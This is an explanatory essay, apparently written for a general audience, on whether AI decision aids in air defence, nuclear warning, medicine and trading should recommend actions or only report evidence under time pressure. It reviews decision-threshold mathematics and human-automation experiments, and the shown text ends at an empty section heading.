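# Should AI advisors recommend action or only report evidence under extreme time pressure?

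## What a machine advisor can show, and how little time there is

A machine advisor is a computer system that monitors for trouble and reports what it finds to a person who must decide what to do. Armed forces use such systems to detect incoming missiles and aircraft, and hospitals use them to monitor patients. Stock exchanges use similar software that stops trading when prices move too far too fast. Some of these systems only report what they detect, others recommend an action, and a few act on their own unless somebody stops them.

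Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have long asked which of these a designer should choose. The question is hardest when people have only seconds or minutes. A doctor with a day to spare can check a computer's advice against the patient's file, while a missile crew may have to accept or reject the advice without checking it. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) summarised workshops on AI in nuclear command, where presenters worried less about AI outputs that people can check without time pressure than about uncheckable outputs meant for rapid decisions.

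### One radar track, seven designs

Take an air defence crew on land. Their radar picks up an object 60 kilometres away, flying towards them at 15 kilometres a minute. It does not answer the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If it is an attacker, it will be overhead in four minutes. What the officer at the console sees in those four minutes depends on the design:

- With raw sensor data, she sees a dot that moves at each sweep of the radar, along with its bearing, height and speed. She has to work out for herself what the dot is.
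- An evidence display adds an estimate of what the dot is and how certain that estimate is: perhaps a 70 percent chance of a hostile aircraft, 25 percent of an airliner with faulty equipment, 5 percent of something else. It names no action.
- A list of options sets out what she could do, such as calling the pilot on the emergency frequency, asking for a fighter to go and look, or firing.
- A recommendation picks one action, say firing, and she remains free to refuse it.
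- A directive may look identical on the screen, but the crew has trained to follow it at once.
- A default action with a veto starts a countdown. The system fires at zero unless she presses a key to stop it.
- Under fully automatic action the system fires, and the screen informs her afterwards.

(Older studies call the evidence display a "status display" and the recommendation a "command display".)

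All seven designs can use the same radar and the same 70 percent estimate. They differ in how much of the decision they leave to the officer and in their default action, which is what the system does if nobody responds in time. The default is to hold fire in the first five designs and to shoot in the last two.

Real weapons can cross that line by switching modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two modes of the US Army's Patriot air defence system, on which Hawley had worked as an engineering psychologist for some 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. Hawley argued that a system with such a veto is in effect fully automatic if its crew is poorly trained, whatever the rules on human control require.

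The distinction between reporting and recommending can be just as unclear. If a crew's rules allow it to fire on anything marked hostile, the word "hostile" on an evidence display functions much like a recommendation to fire, even though it names no action.

### Four stages of automation

The usual way of sorting such designs comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides the work a machine can take over into four stages, based on how people handle information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. For the crew above, the radar acquires information when it finds the object, and software analyses that information to estimate what the object is. A person or a machine then selects a response, and launching a missile carries it out.

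Showing raw data automates only the acquisition of information, while an evidence display also automates its analysis. A list of options, a recommendation and a directive automate progressively more of the selection. The countdown and the fully automatic design also carry out the decision. Researchers often grade how much the machine does at each stage from level 1, where people do everything, to level 10, where the machine acts without consulting anyone.

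Once a machine has formed its estimate, the designer must decide whether it should also recommend an action. This is the step from analysing information to selecting a decision, and an experiment can isolate it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which developed faults such as leaking or blocked valves. One version of their computer aid only diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the repairs and adjustments to make, which the student then made by hand. The most automated version made them itself once the student had confirmed the plan. Comparing the first two versions shows how the advice itself affects people.

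The four stages are more useful for sorting designs than for predicting how people will use them. They leave out a crew's training, its rules and its commander's temper. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have criticised models of this family, agreed with the researcher Kaber that models built on human information processing may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens in real systems.

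### Two kinds of error, and a bias

A false alarm is warning of, or acting on, a threat that does not exist, and a miss is failing to warn of, or act on, a real one. Machines and people can both make these errors, and one can be wrong when the other is right. For example, software can raise a false alarm that an officer rightly ignores.

No warning system can avoid both missed attacks and false alarms. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines the 2011 missile warning instruction from US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. The instruction splits warning into three jobs: picking a launch out of background noise such as sun glare or the aurora, sorting threatening launches from harmless ones, and telling command centres who launched what, when and where. Each job produces some mistaken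 reports. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of these reports, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". A more sensitive setting detects more real launches but also mistakes sun glare for a launch more often. The right setting depends partly on the base rate, meaning how likely an attack was before the signal arrived.

Automation bias is a fault in how people use a machine, in which they follow its output, or the absence of a warning, against other available evidence. An officer who sees a dot turn towards her and does nothing because no warning has sounded shows the bias as much as one who fires because the screen recommends it. Manzey and colleagues, building on work by Mosier and Skitka in the 1990s, separate two ways this happens. A person may never look at the other evidence, or she may look, see that it contradicts the machine, and follow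 the machine anyway. Time to check helps someone who never looked, but it may not help someone who looked and deferred.

In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested whether people rely more on an automated tool when they are rushed. Participants had five minutes to match missiles to missions, either by hand or with a tool that produced a workable but usually imperfect plan. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to replan. Time pressure doubled the odds of using the tool (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but overall scores did not change significantly. The study analysed only 16 people, most of them from MIT, and using the tool more does not necessarily mean trusting it wrongly. The best score under pressure went to someone who accepted the tool's plan as good enough and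 then improved one part of it. Some others admitted afterwards that they should have used the tool but had been too rushed to think of it.

### The time budget

The time budget runs from first detection to the last moment a decision can still affect the outcome. It is always shorter than the time to impact, because the response also takes time.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives notional figures from public sources that show how little time a ship's crew could have. If the ship's radar detects a hypersonic missile 310 kilometres away, and the missile covers about 206 kilometres a minute, it will hit the ship a minute and a half later. One of the interceptors the students list flies 72 kilometres a minute, so it needs about 17 seconds to reach a point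 20 kilometres from the ship. To meet the missile there, the crew would have to fire within roughly 68 seconds of detecting it, and they would not get a second try.

The students then divided an engagement into 17 steps, from collecting data to deciding whether to shoot again, and rated how dangerous it would be to automate each one. The machine would act alone on the low-danger steps. For the two riskiest, checking whether friendly forces were close to the target and choosing how to attack, the machine would offer options and a person would decide. This mix was too slow for their middle scenario, a missile that arrives 9.7 minutes after detection, and they concluded that defenders would probably have to accept more risk. That conclusion depends on a weak estimate of how long a person needs for each step. The students divided the time in their slowest scenario, a drone that arrives after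 58.7 minutes, evenly among the 17 steps, which gives a person almost three and a half minutes for each. They did not time a real crew, and the result might change if a crew could check for friendly aircraft in thirty seconds.

There must be some minimum time below which a person adds nothing. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 advocacy piece from Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts it at about three seconds, with useful gains in understanding up to about seven. It proposes that US law require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot, with an exemption for systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. These figures come mostly from studies of drivers who take back control of automated cars. Seeing that a lorry has stopped ahead is simpler than working out whose aircraft is on a radar screen, so the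 minimum for a weapons crew may well be higher. Below that minimum, it hardly matters whether the machine gives evidence or a recommendation, because nobody has time to read either.

Nuclear warning allows more time, but more people share it. Satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, and an intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. A missile from a submarine near the coast needs only about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, also subtracts the time needed to launch American missiles in response, two minutes for those on land and twelve for those on submarines, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes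 for detection, assessment and decision together. The early warning crew in Colorado gets three of those minutes to judge whether the attack is real, as Welna (2017) reported for American public radio. The president gets what remains, which is at most twelve minutes by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account and less than ten by the estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

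Those last figures assume that the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. A later version of the Congressional Research Service primer notes that launching before impact was never the only option, even in the Cold War, because bombers could take off early and submarines might survive an attack. A president willing to rely on them could wait. The time available therefore depends on the decision being made as well as on how fast the missile flies, and governments can lengthen it by building forces that could survive an attack.

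### Four domains side by side

Errors have different consequences in hospitals and on stock exchanges than in the military cases. A false alarm at a bedside usually means a short walk for a nurse, but hundreds of them produce alarm fatigue, in which staff respond slowly or not at all because so many earlier alarms needed no action. On an exchange, a false alarm causes an unnecessary pause in trading. In air defence, a single false alarm can lead to friendly fire, an attack by a force on its own side or an ally.

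| Domain | Typical time budget | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Can people undo the action? | What the machine delivers today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear early warning | About 3 minutes for the warning crew, 10 to 12 at most for the president | A nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked, and its reply | Loss of land-based missiles, and perhaps of leaders, before any response | No: nobody can recall a ballistic missile | Evidence: detected launches, tracks and likely targets, which people then assess |
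| Air defence | Seconds to about an hour, depending on the threat and the radar | Friendly fire, or the loss of an airliner | A hit on a ship, a base or a city | Barely: an operator may be able to abort an interceptor in flight | The whole range, from labelled tracks to automatic fire with a veto |
| Hospital alarms | Minutes in a cardiac arrest, hours in a slow decline | A wasted visit or needless treatment, and alarm fatigue over time | Death or lasting injury | Often: staff can stop many treatments, though not take back a dose | Mostly alarms; some alerts name a treatment, and some devices give orders |
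| Trading halts | Seconds or less while prices fall | A few minutes without trading | Losses that spread before anyone reacts | Largely: trading resumes after the pause | A default action: an automatic pause at preset limits |

One design is unlikely to suit all four cases in the table. An exchange can let software act first because the action is a pause, which does little harm and ends automatically. Doing the same in nuclear warning would give a machine the only irreversible decision in the table, even though people still have a few minutes to question the evidence. A hospital can tolerate excessive warnings on a single night, but not every night.

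Air defence is the awkward case because both errors kill and the time available varies about fortyfold within the student scenarios alone. A crew with most of an hour can weigh the evidence for itself, but some commanders already no longer expect that in the shortest engagements. In Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025), the US Army's Lieutenant General Sean Gainey expects future AI-enabled defences against drones and missiles to work in that order. Even Hawley, who has doubts about automatic mode, accepts that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for a person to take direct part in each step.

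The US military applies different standards even within missile warning. For attacks on North America, the instruction that Hayes analysed requires warnings to be unambiguous, because a mistaken one could start a nuclear war. For short-range missiles fired at troops in the field, where a false alarm means troops lose a few minutes taking shelter, it prioritises speed over certainty and openly allows more false reports.

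## How a recommendation turns evidence into a threshold for action

A short calculation shows how the costs of a false alarm and a miss determine when somebody should act.

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, given everything the officer at the console knows. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, each counted as the extra harm compared with making the right choice. If she acts, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. If she holds back, the expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is better when holding back would cost more on average, which works out as:

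p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which converts evidence that is a matter of degree into a yes or a no (Swets, 1992, *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*). It is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, 25 percent if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and 80 percent if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. An officer whose screen shows a 70 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile should fire if her threshold is 25 percent and hold fire if it is 80 percent.

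### The same radar signal, opposite advice

The probability p depends on the new signal and on the base rate. Bayes' rule combines them most simply in odds, where a probability of 1 in 20 becomes odds of 1 to 19:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds the officer should assign to the threat after the signal arrives. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the signal appears when the threat is real than when it is not.

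Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier marks 95 percent of hostile aircraft as hostile and wrongly marks 5 percent of harmless ones, which gives its mark a likelihood ratio of 19. Near a battle, perhaps 1 unidentified aircraft in 20 is hostile. Out of 4,000 unidentified aircraft there, the classifier would mark 190 of the 200 hostile ones and 190 of the 3,800 harmless ones, so a marked aircraft has a 50 percent chance of being hostile. In a quiet sector, where 1 in 200 is hostile, it would mark 19 hostile aircraft and 199 harmless ones out of the same number, so the chance is about 9 percent. If missing a hostile aircraft is three times as bad as firing on a harmless one, the crew should fire when the chance that an aircraft is hostile is above 25 percent. They should therefore fire on a marked aircraft near the battle and hold fire in the quiet sector, although the radar and software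 work equally well in both places.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, express the same rule as the weakest evidence that justifies acting. The likelihood ratio must exceed the odds against a threat multiplied by C_F/C_M. This threshold is about 6 near the battle and 66 in the quiet sector. The classifier's mark has a likelihood ratio of 19 in both places, so it justifies acting only near the battle.

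Software that recommends firing must therefore include a base rate for hostile aircraft and a judgment of how bad it would be to fire wrongly compared with wrongly holding fire, even if nobody wrote them down. Someone may have chosen them months earlier for a different war. A display that only reports evidence leaves that judgment to the officer, but if it gives a 70 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile, it already includes a base rate. To let the officer supply the base rate too, it would have to show only the strength of the signal, for example that a hostile aircraft is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to produce it.

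A threshold for recommending action implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody has stated the ratio. If a machine recommends firing once the probability of a threat reaches 10 percent, its threshold implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A commander might reject that ratio if someone told him about it. Herzog (2016) noted in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in health care are often unaware of the ratio their own thresholds imply, or reluctant to reveal it.

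The officer will not necessarily do the weighing better. Meyer and Kuchar review decades of experiments in which people adjusted their thresholds too little when base rates or costs changed, including studies of military target detection and of reading dental X-rays. She may know that her sector is quiet and still fire too readily. This is an argument for letting the machine do the calculation, provided the crew can see and correct the base rate it uses.

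### A warning of a nuclear attack

When an event is very rare, even an excellent sensor can produce mostly false alarms. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes this problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would be true, even with sensitive detectors.

A missile warning system might detect 99 percent of real attacks and give a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the cases where there is no attack, which is a likelihood ratio of 990. If the chance of an attack was one in a million before the signal, it is still only about 0.1 percent afterwards. If a crisis had already raised that chance to one in 1,000, the same signal would bring it to about 50 percent, roughly 500 times higher than in the first case. Real systems have produced false alarms, but the base rate of attacks is a judgement about politics because there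 is no record of nuclear missile attacks from which to measure it.

If the probability that an attack is real is 0.1 percent, launching missiles would make sense only if failing to launch under a real attack were about 1,000 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft does much less harm if the alarm is false, so it might be sensible at the same probability. Because the same evidence can justify one action but not another, a recommendation has to be about a particular action, while a display of the evidence can inform both decisions.

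Gathering more evidence is also an action. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one they should withhold treatment, above the upper one they should treat, and in between they should order a test. For a missile warning crew, the test might be checking a second sensor of a different kind. When too little time remains for a test, the middle range disappears, and the doctor or crew must decide whether to act on the probability they already have.

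### Telling better judgement from a lower threshold

A person who starts acting on weaker evidence will miss fewer threats and raise more false alarms, which can look like an improvement to anyone who counts only the misses. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists have used since the 1940s, separates the ability to distinguish threats from harmless events from the willingness to act. It uses the hit rate H, the share of real threats on which a person acts, and the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless events on which she acts:

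d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the center of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. Sensitivity, d', is higher when a person or machine separates threats from harmless events more reliably. The criterion, c, reflects how much evidence she requires before acting, so a lower value means she acts on less.

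An officer with 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms has a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports that c was 0.34 lower in people who received an AI recommendation with an explanation. If the officer's c fell by that much and her d' stayed the same, her false alarms would rise from 20 to about 31 percent and her misses would fall from 20 to about 12 percent. With equal numbers of hostile and harmless aircraft, her accuracy would drop only from 80 to 79 percent, so the change could easily be overlooked in a study that measured accuracy alone.

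Whether the shift does harm depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Among the 4,000 aircraft near the battle, it would prevent about 16 misses and add about 410 false alarms, which does more harm than good if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. If half the aircraft were hostile, the same shift would be worth making. A recommendation can therefore improve decisions without improving anyone's judgement, but only if it moves people towards the right threshold.

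### Checking the machine against its own sensor

Designers often rely on a human operator to catch an automatic monitor's mistakes. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the two as noisy detectors whose information partly overlaps. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the machine the best hit and false alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to alarms. They expected large gains from setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

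A second opinion adds much less if it rests on the same evidence as the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the probability rises to 83.1 percent. But if the AI has mainly summarised the X-ray the doctor has already read, its flag adds almost nothing.

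The officer in the quiet sector can make the same mistake. The classifier marks an aircraft as hostile, which raises the probability that it is hostile to 9 percent. She looks at the same radar track, agrees, and counts her own view as a second signal with a likelihood ratio of 19. She now puts the probability at 64 percent, well above her threshold of 25 percent. If her view rests only on what the classifier already took from the track, the probability is still 9 percent. Calling the pilot might give her new evidence.

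Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect, and in their model a weak AI with a moderate overlap can leave people worse off than no AI at all. Better software does not necessarily reduce the overlap; that may take a new sensor or a new kind of record. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information the AI lacked did. The radiologists made the same error, treating the predictions as independent of their own information, and also gave the predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people can unlearn these mistakes, most cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help.

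In a laboratory study, *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) varied how much a person and an alarm relied on the same information. The person and alarm together became less sensitive as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

People can add a great deal when they have information that the machine lacks. In *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) had 24 people classify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. The computer used four clues, each of which was right 60 percent of the time. Only the people could use a fifth clue, the side of the screen where an aircraft appeared, which was right 76 percent of the time. When the computer's clues split two against two, it could do no better than chance. People who identified every aircraft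 themselves followed the fifth clue in 75 percent of these cases when a new aircraft appeared every 11 seconds, but in only 61 percent when one appeared every 4 seconds.

At the faster pace, people did better when the computer identified an aircraft only if at least three of its clues agreed and marked the rest as unknown, which showed them where to look. With this design, they followed the fifth clue in 71 percent of the split cases, compared with 64.5 percent when the computer labelled every aircraft and people could reverse its labels. The difference between these two designs may be due to chance.

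People and machines make somewhat different mistakes when judging the same evidence. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how people and four AI models judged whether images were synthetic. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, but people's results correlated only weakly with any one model's, at 0.26 to 0.34. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a smaller gap on AI safety questions, with correlations of 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. A human check may therefore be more useful than a check by a second AI, but it is not independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of mammograms, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

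### What a yes or no leaves out

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a person could gain from an alarm that only sounds or stays silent, assuming that her information is independent of the alarm's and that she weights both correctly. A person and an alarm that each have a sensitivity (d') of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm has a d' of 2 and the person a d' of 1, they can reach only about 2.06. When the miss and false-alarm rates are equal, adding the person raises the hit rate from 84 to 85 percent. If the alarm had reported the full strength of its evidence, the pair could have reached a d' of 2.24, or a hit rate of about 87 percent.

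Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared an alarm with two messages, "Danger" and "Safe", with one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Screeners had nine seconds to judge each image of a bag. For a system that was right 80 percent of the time, the four messages should have divided every 100 bags like this:

| Message | Bags | Bags with a forbidden item | Chance of a forbidden item |
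|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Warning | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Possible safe | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Safe | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The two-message alarm merges the top two rows into "Danger," with a 63 percent chance of a forbidden item, and the bottom two into "Safe," with a 10 percent chance. A screener who should open bags only when the chance is at least 50 percent would open all the "Warning" bags needlessly. One who should open them at 15 percent would let the "Possible safe" bags through. With the four separate messages, both screeners can apply their own thresholds. Neither set of messages names an action.

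Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such likelihood alarms in 1988 on people who were doing a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They found that the alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

Zhou, however, found no significant difference between the two kinds of alarm when the system was right 70 or 80 percent of the time. At 90 percent, people with the four-message alarm reached a d' of 1.87, worse than the machine's 2.56, while those with the two-message alarm did slightly better than the machine. Each reliability group had only six people, so the result needs repeating. The two extra messages could also help less often at 90 percent, where they applied to only 16 bags in 100, compared with 36 at 80 percent.

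## What experiments found when evidence and recommendations were compared

A recommendation should help when it is right and do harm when it is wrong, so an experiment has to measure both effects. Ideally, it would compare people given an evidence display, people given a recommendation and people given no help, and some of the machine's output would be wrong. Researchers have run such comparisons since about 1990, first on simulated aircraft and later with doctors and members of the public. The older results mostly favour the evidence display, while those from the best recent experiment with doctors lean towards the recommendation.

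### Pilots, targets and gauges

Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked 32 people to identify simulated aircraft. One group worked alone. The other three had a computer that described the aircraft's status, recommended an identification, or did both. All three kinds of help were about equally useful when the computer was right, but when it was wrong, performance fell least among the people who had only the status information.

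Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the same comparison with 27 commercial pilots. Each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving flight simulator, most of them with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. The two kinds of ice call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make a stall worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had an evidence display that showed where the ice was, and nine had an aid that recommended what to do about it. The aids were right 70 percent of the time.

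*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled 30 percent of the time without an aid, 18 percent when they had an aid and it was right, and 89 percent when it was wrong. Weighted by how often the aid was right, the stall rate with an aid was about 39 percent, which is worse than having no aid. At those rates, an aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to break even. The published rates do not separate the evidence display from the recommendation display, but wrong information from either one left pilots worse off than no information. The harm was greater with the recommendation display, and also greater in kinds of icing the pilots did not know.

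Sarter and Schroeder concluded that high-risk work should use evidence displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, were less strict. They thought a recommendation might be better when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of a wrong action, and gave a stall as their example. The example is odd because, in their own data, an unreliable aid did more harm than good in stalls. They also suggested an evidence display when a wrong action would have serious consequences or when there is time to think, which fits the data better. This leaves open what to do when a wrong action would have serious consequences and there is no time to think, as is the case for an air defence crew.

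Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied how reliable the aid was. Their 18 participants had to match enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. The computer either organised the information or also recommended engagements, in three versions that left progressively less to the person. Correct help made people faster than working by hand. The more reliable aid's occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more when it recommended engagements than when it only organised information. The less reliable aid's mistakes hurt performance under both designs. People therefore seem least prepared to catch a wrong recommendation when the aid is usually right. The sample was small, but the result agrees with the findings from Crocoll and Coury and from the pilots.

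People can follow wrong advice even when they know a better source is in front of them. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students steer a simulated aircraft while watching a map and four gauges. A gauge that entered its red zone stayed there for ten seconds unless the student pressed the right button. Half the students also had a computer that announced events and told them what to press. The computer was right 94 percent of the time, and the students knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate.

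In Skitka's experiment, students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students with only the instruments missed 0.18. On the six occasions when the computer told them to do something the instruments contradicted, students obeyed 3.92 times on average, and only one student never obeyed. They made these errors even though they thought the computer was right only about 82 percent of the time. The computer still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 scored events, compared with 84 for those without it. The experiment did not test an evidence display, so it cannot show whether a computer that announced events without telling students which button to press would have kept the benefit and avoided some of the errors.

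### Trauma clinicians with thirty seconds to decide

The closest test of this question under a real deadline comes from emergency medicine. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) built displays for teams that treat badly injured children. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians from six US hospital systems and analysed the decisions of 34, excluding one who had trouble with the study videos.

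Each clinician worked through 12 cases drawn from real patients. A recorded voice reported what the ambulance crew and then the examining doctor had found, which took a minute and a half on average. The clinician had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to say whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. That made 24 decisions each and 816 in all. The researchers picked difficult cases, in which a statistical model put the risk of needing one of the two treatments near the middle of its range.

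Three cases came with no support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a recommendation on each treatment after the recording ended. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
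| Evidence and recommendation, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Evidence alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Evidence and recommendation, against evidence alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise the accuracy of a clinician who is right 55 percent of the time to about 69 percent, and an odds ratio of 1.26 would raise it to about 61 percent. Only the first of the three results is statistically significant. The direct comparison between recommendations and evidence, in the bottom row, did not find a reliable difference, so the table does not show that recommendations work and evidence does not. Neither kind of support slowed participants down.

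The gain may also not have come from the recommendation itself. The display showed the model's estimate of the patient's risk at the same time, and the clinicians given only evidence never saw that estimate. A risk estimate doesn't name an action, so under the definitions used here it counts as evidence. A fairer test would have shown the estimate to both groups.

Clinicians often answered and moved on to the next case before the advice appeared. They did so in 103 of the 306 decisions for which the computer had correct advice and in 31 of the 102 for which its advice was wrong. The published counts imply that clinicians who left early were right at least two-thirds of the time, while those who stayed and saw the advice were right 61 percent of the time. Those who left early may have had easier decisions, but they had seen only what an evidence display shows, so the recommendation cannot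 account for their results.

When advice did arrive in time, it rarely changed clinicians' answers. Correct advice led them to switch from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times, and wrong advice led them to switch from a right answer to a wrong one twice. Mastrianni and colleagues did not detect any effect of the advice's correctness on the accuracy of decisions. They think recommendations that contradicted clinicians mainly prompted them to reconsider. Several clinicians described this effect, including an emergency doctor who found it useful to stop and think even when the AI might be wrong. A surgeon found the same experience unsettling. Twelve clinicians ignored the recommendations altogether.

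The clinicians worried much less about the evidence display, which one surgical resident expected to be fairly objective. Mastrianni and colleagues saw a risk in that, because a display can mislead by what it emphasises or leaves out. Their display showed whether each finding was normal but not which examinations were still missing, and about half of the first answers came before the recording reached the doctor's examination.

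### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Benk and Miller found a lower threshold in people given AI recommendations. In their experiment, 290 members of the British public judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The puzzles included misleading words, and the AI's answers were right 70 percent of the time. One group had no AI. Another could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty but received no recommendation. The other three groups received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations.

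Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the decision threshold did. People who received a bare recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who had no AI (c, the measure of the threshold, was 0.19 lower). Adding an explanation made the shift larger, and adding tools for exploring alternatives did not remove it. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those who had no AI. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle made people better at telling real themes from false ones but did not affect their threshold.

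Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it is less clear whether it was harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme. Their threshold was about 1.16, where zero means no leaning either way. If themes were present about half the time, and accepting an absent theme was as bad as rejecting a present one, the recommendation moved people in the right direction.

The group without a recommendation also took much longer, 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9 with a bare recommendation. The extra time, roughly 20 seconds, would matter little to an investigator going through files, but it is more than a quarter of the 68 seconds the ship's crew had in the earlier hypersonic missile example. Participants probably spent some of it using the exploration tools, which a simple evidence display would not have. They had no deadline, so we can't tell from the experiment what they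 would have done with only 29 seconds.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) isolated the wording of the advice more cleanly than the other studies here. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and to send either medical help or the police. Participants were to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Some saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others saw the same output as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The researchers had trained one version of the model to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

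Participants who had no AI did not treat men differently by race or religion. When the biased model made recommendations, clinicians had about 1.5 times the odds of calling the police for an African-American man as for a white man. The odds were also about 1.5 times as high for a Muslim man as for a man whose religion the summary did not mention. Non-experts showed a similar or slightly larger bias. When the biased model only flagged a risk of violence, these differences disappeared among both clinicians and non-experts.

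The reason seems to be that people paid much less attention to the flags:

| How much the AI's advice raised the odds of calling the police | Fair model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians, flag | 1.57 | 0.87 (no clear effect) |
| Non-experts, recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Non-experts, flag | 1.18 (no clear effect) | 0.99 (no clear effect) |

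Clinicians made some use of the fair model's flags and none of the biased model's, as a designer would hope. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable. Non-experts ignored both models' flags. This protected them from the biased model's influence, but they may also have missed useful warnings from the fair one. The experiment cannot show how many, because it measured bias rather than correct decisions. Participants also responded to an imagined emergency at their own pace, so people under time pressure might be less able to disregard a flag.

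### What a deadline changes

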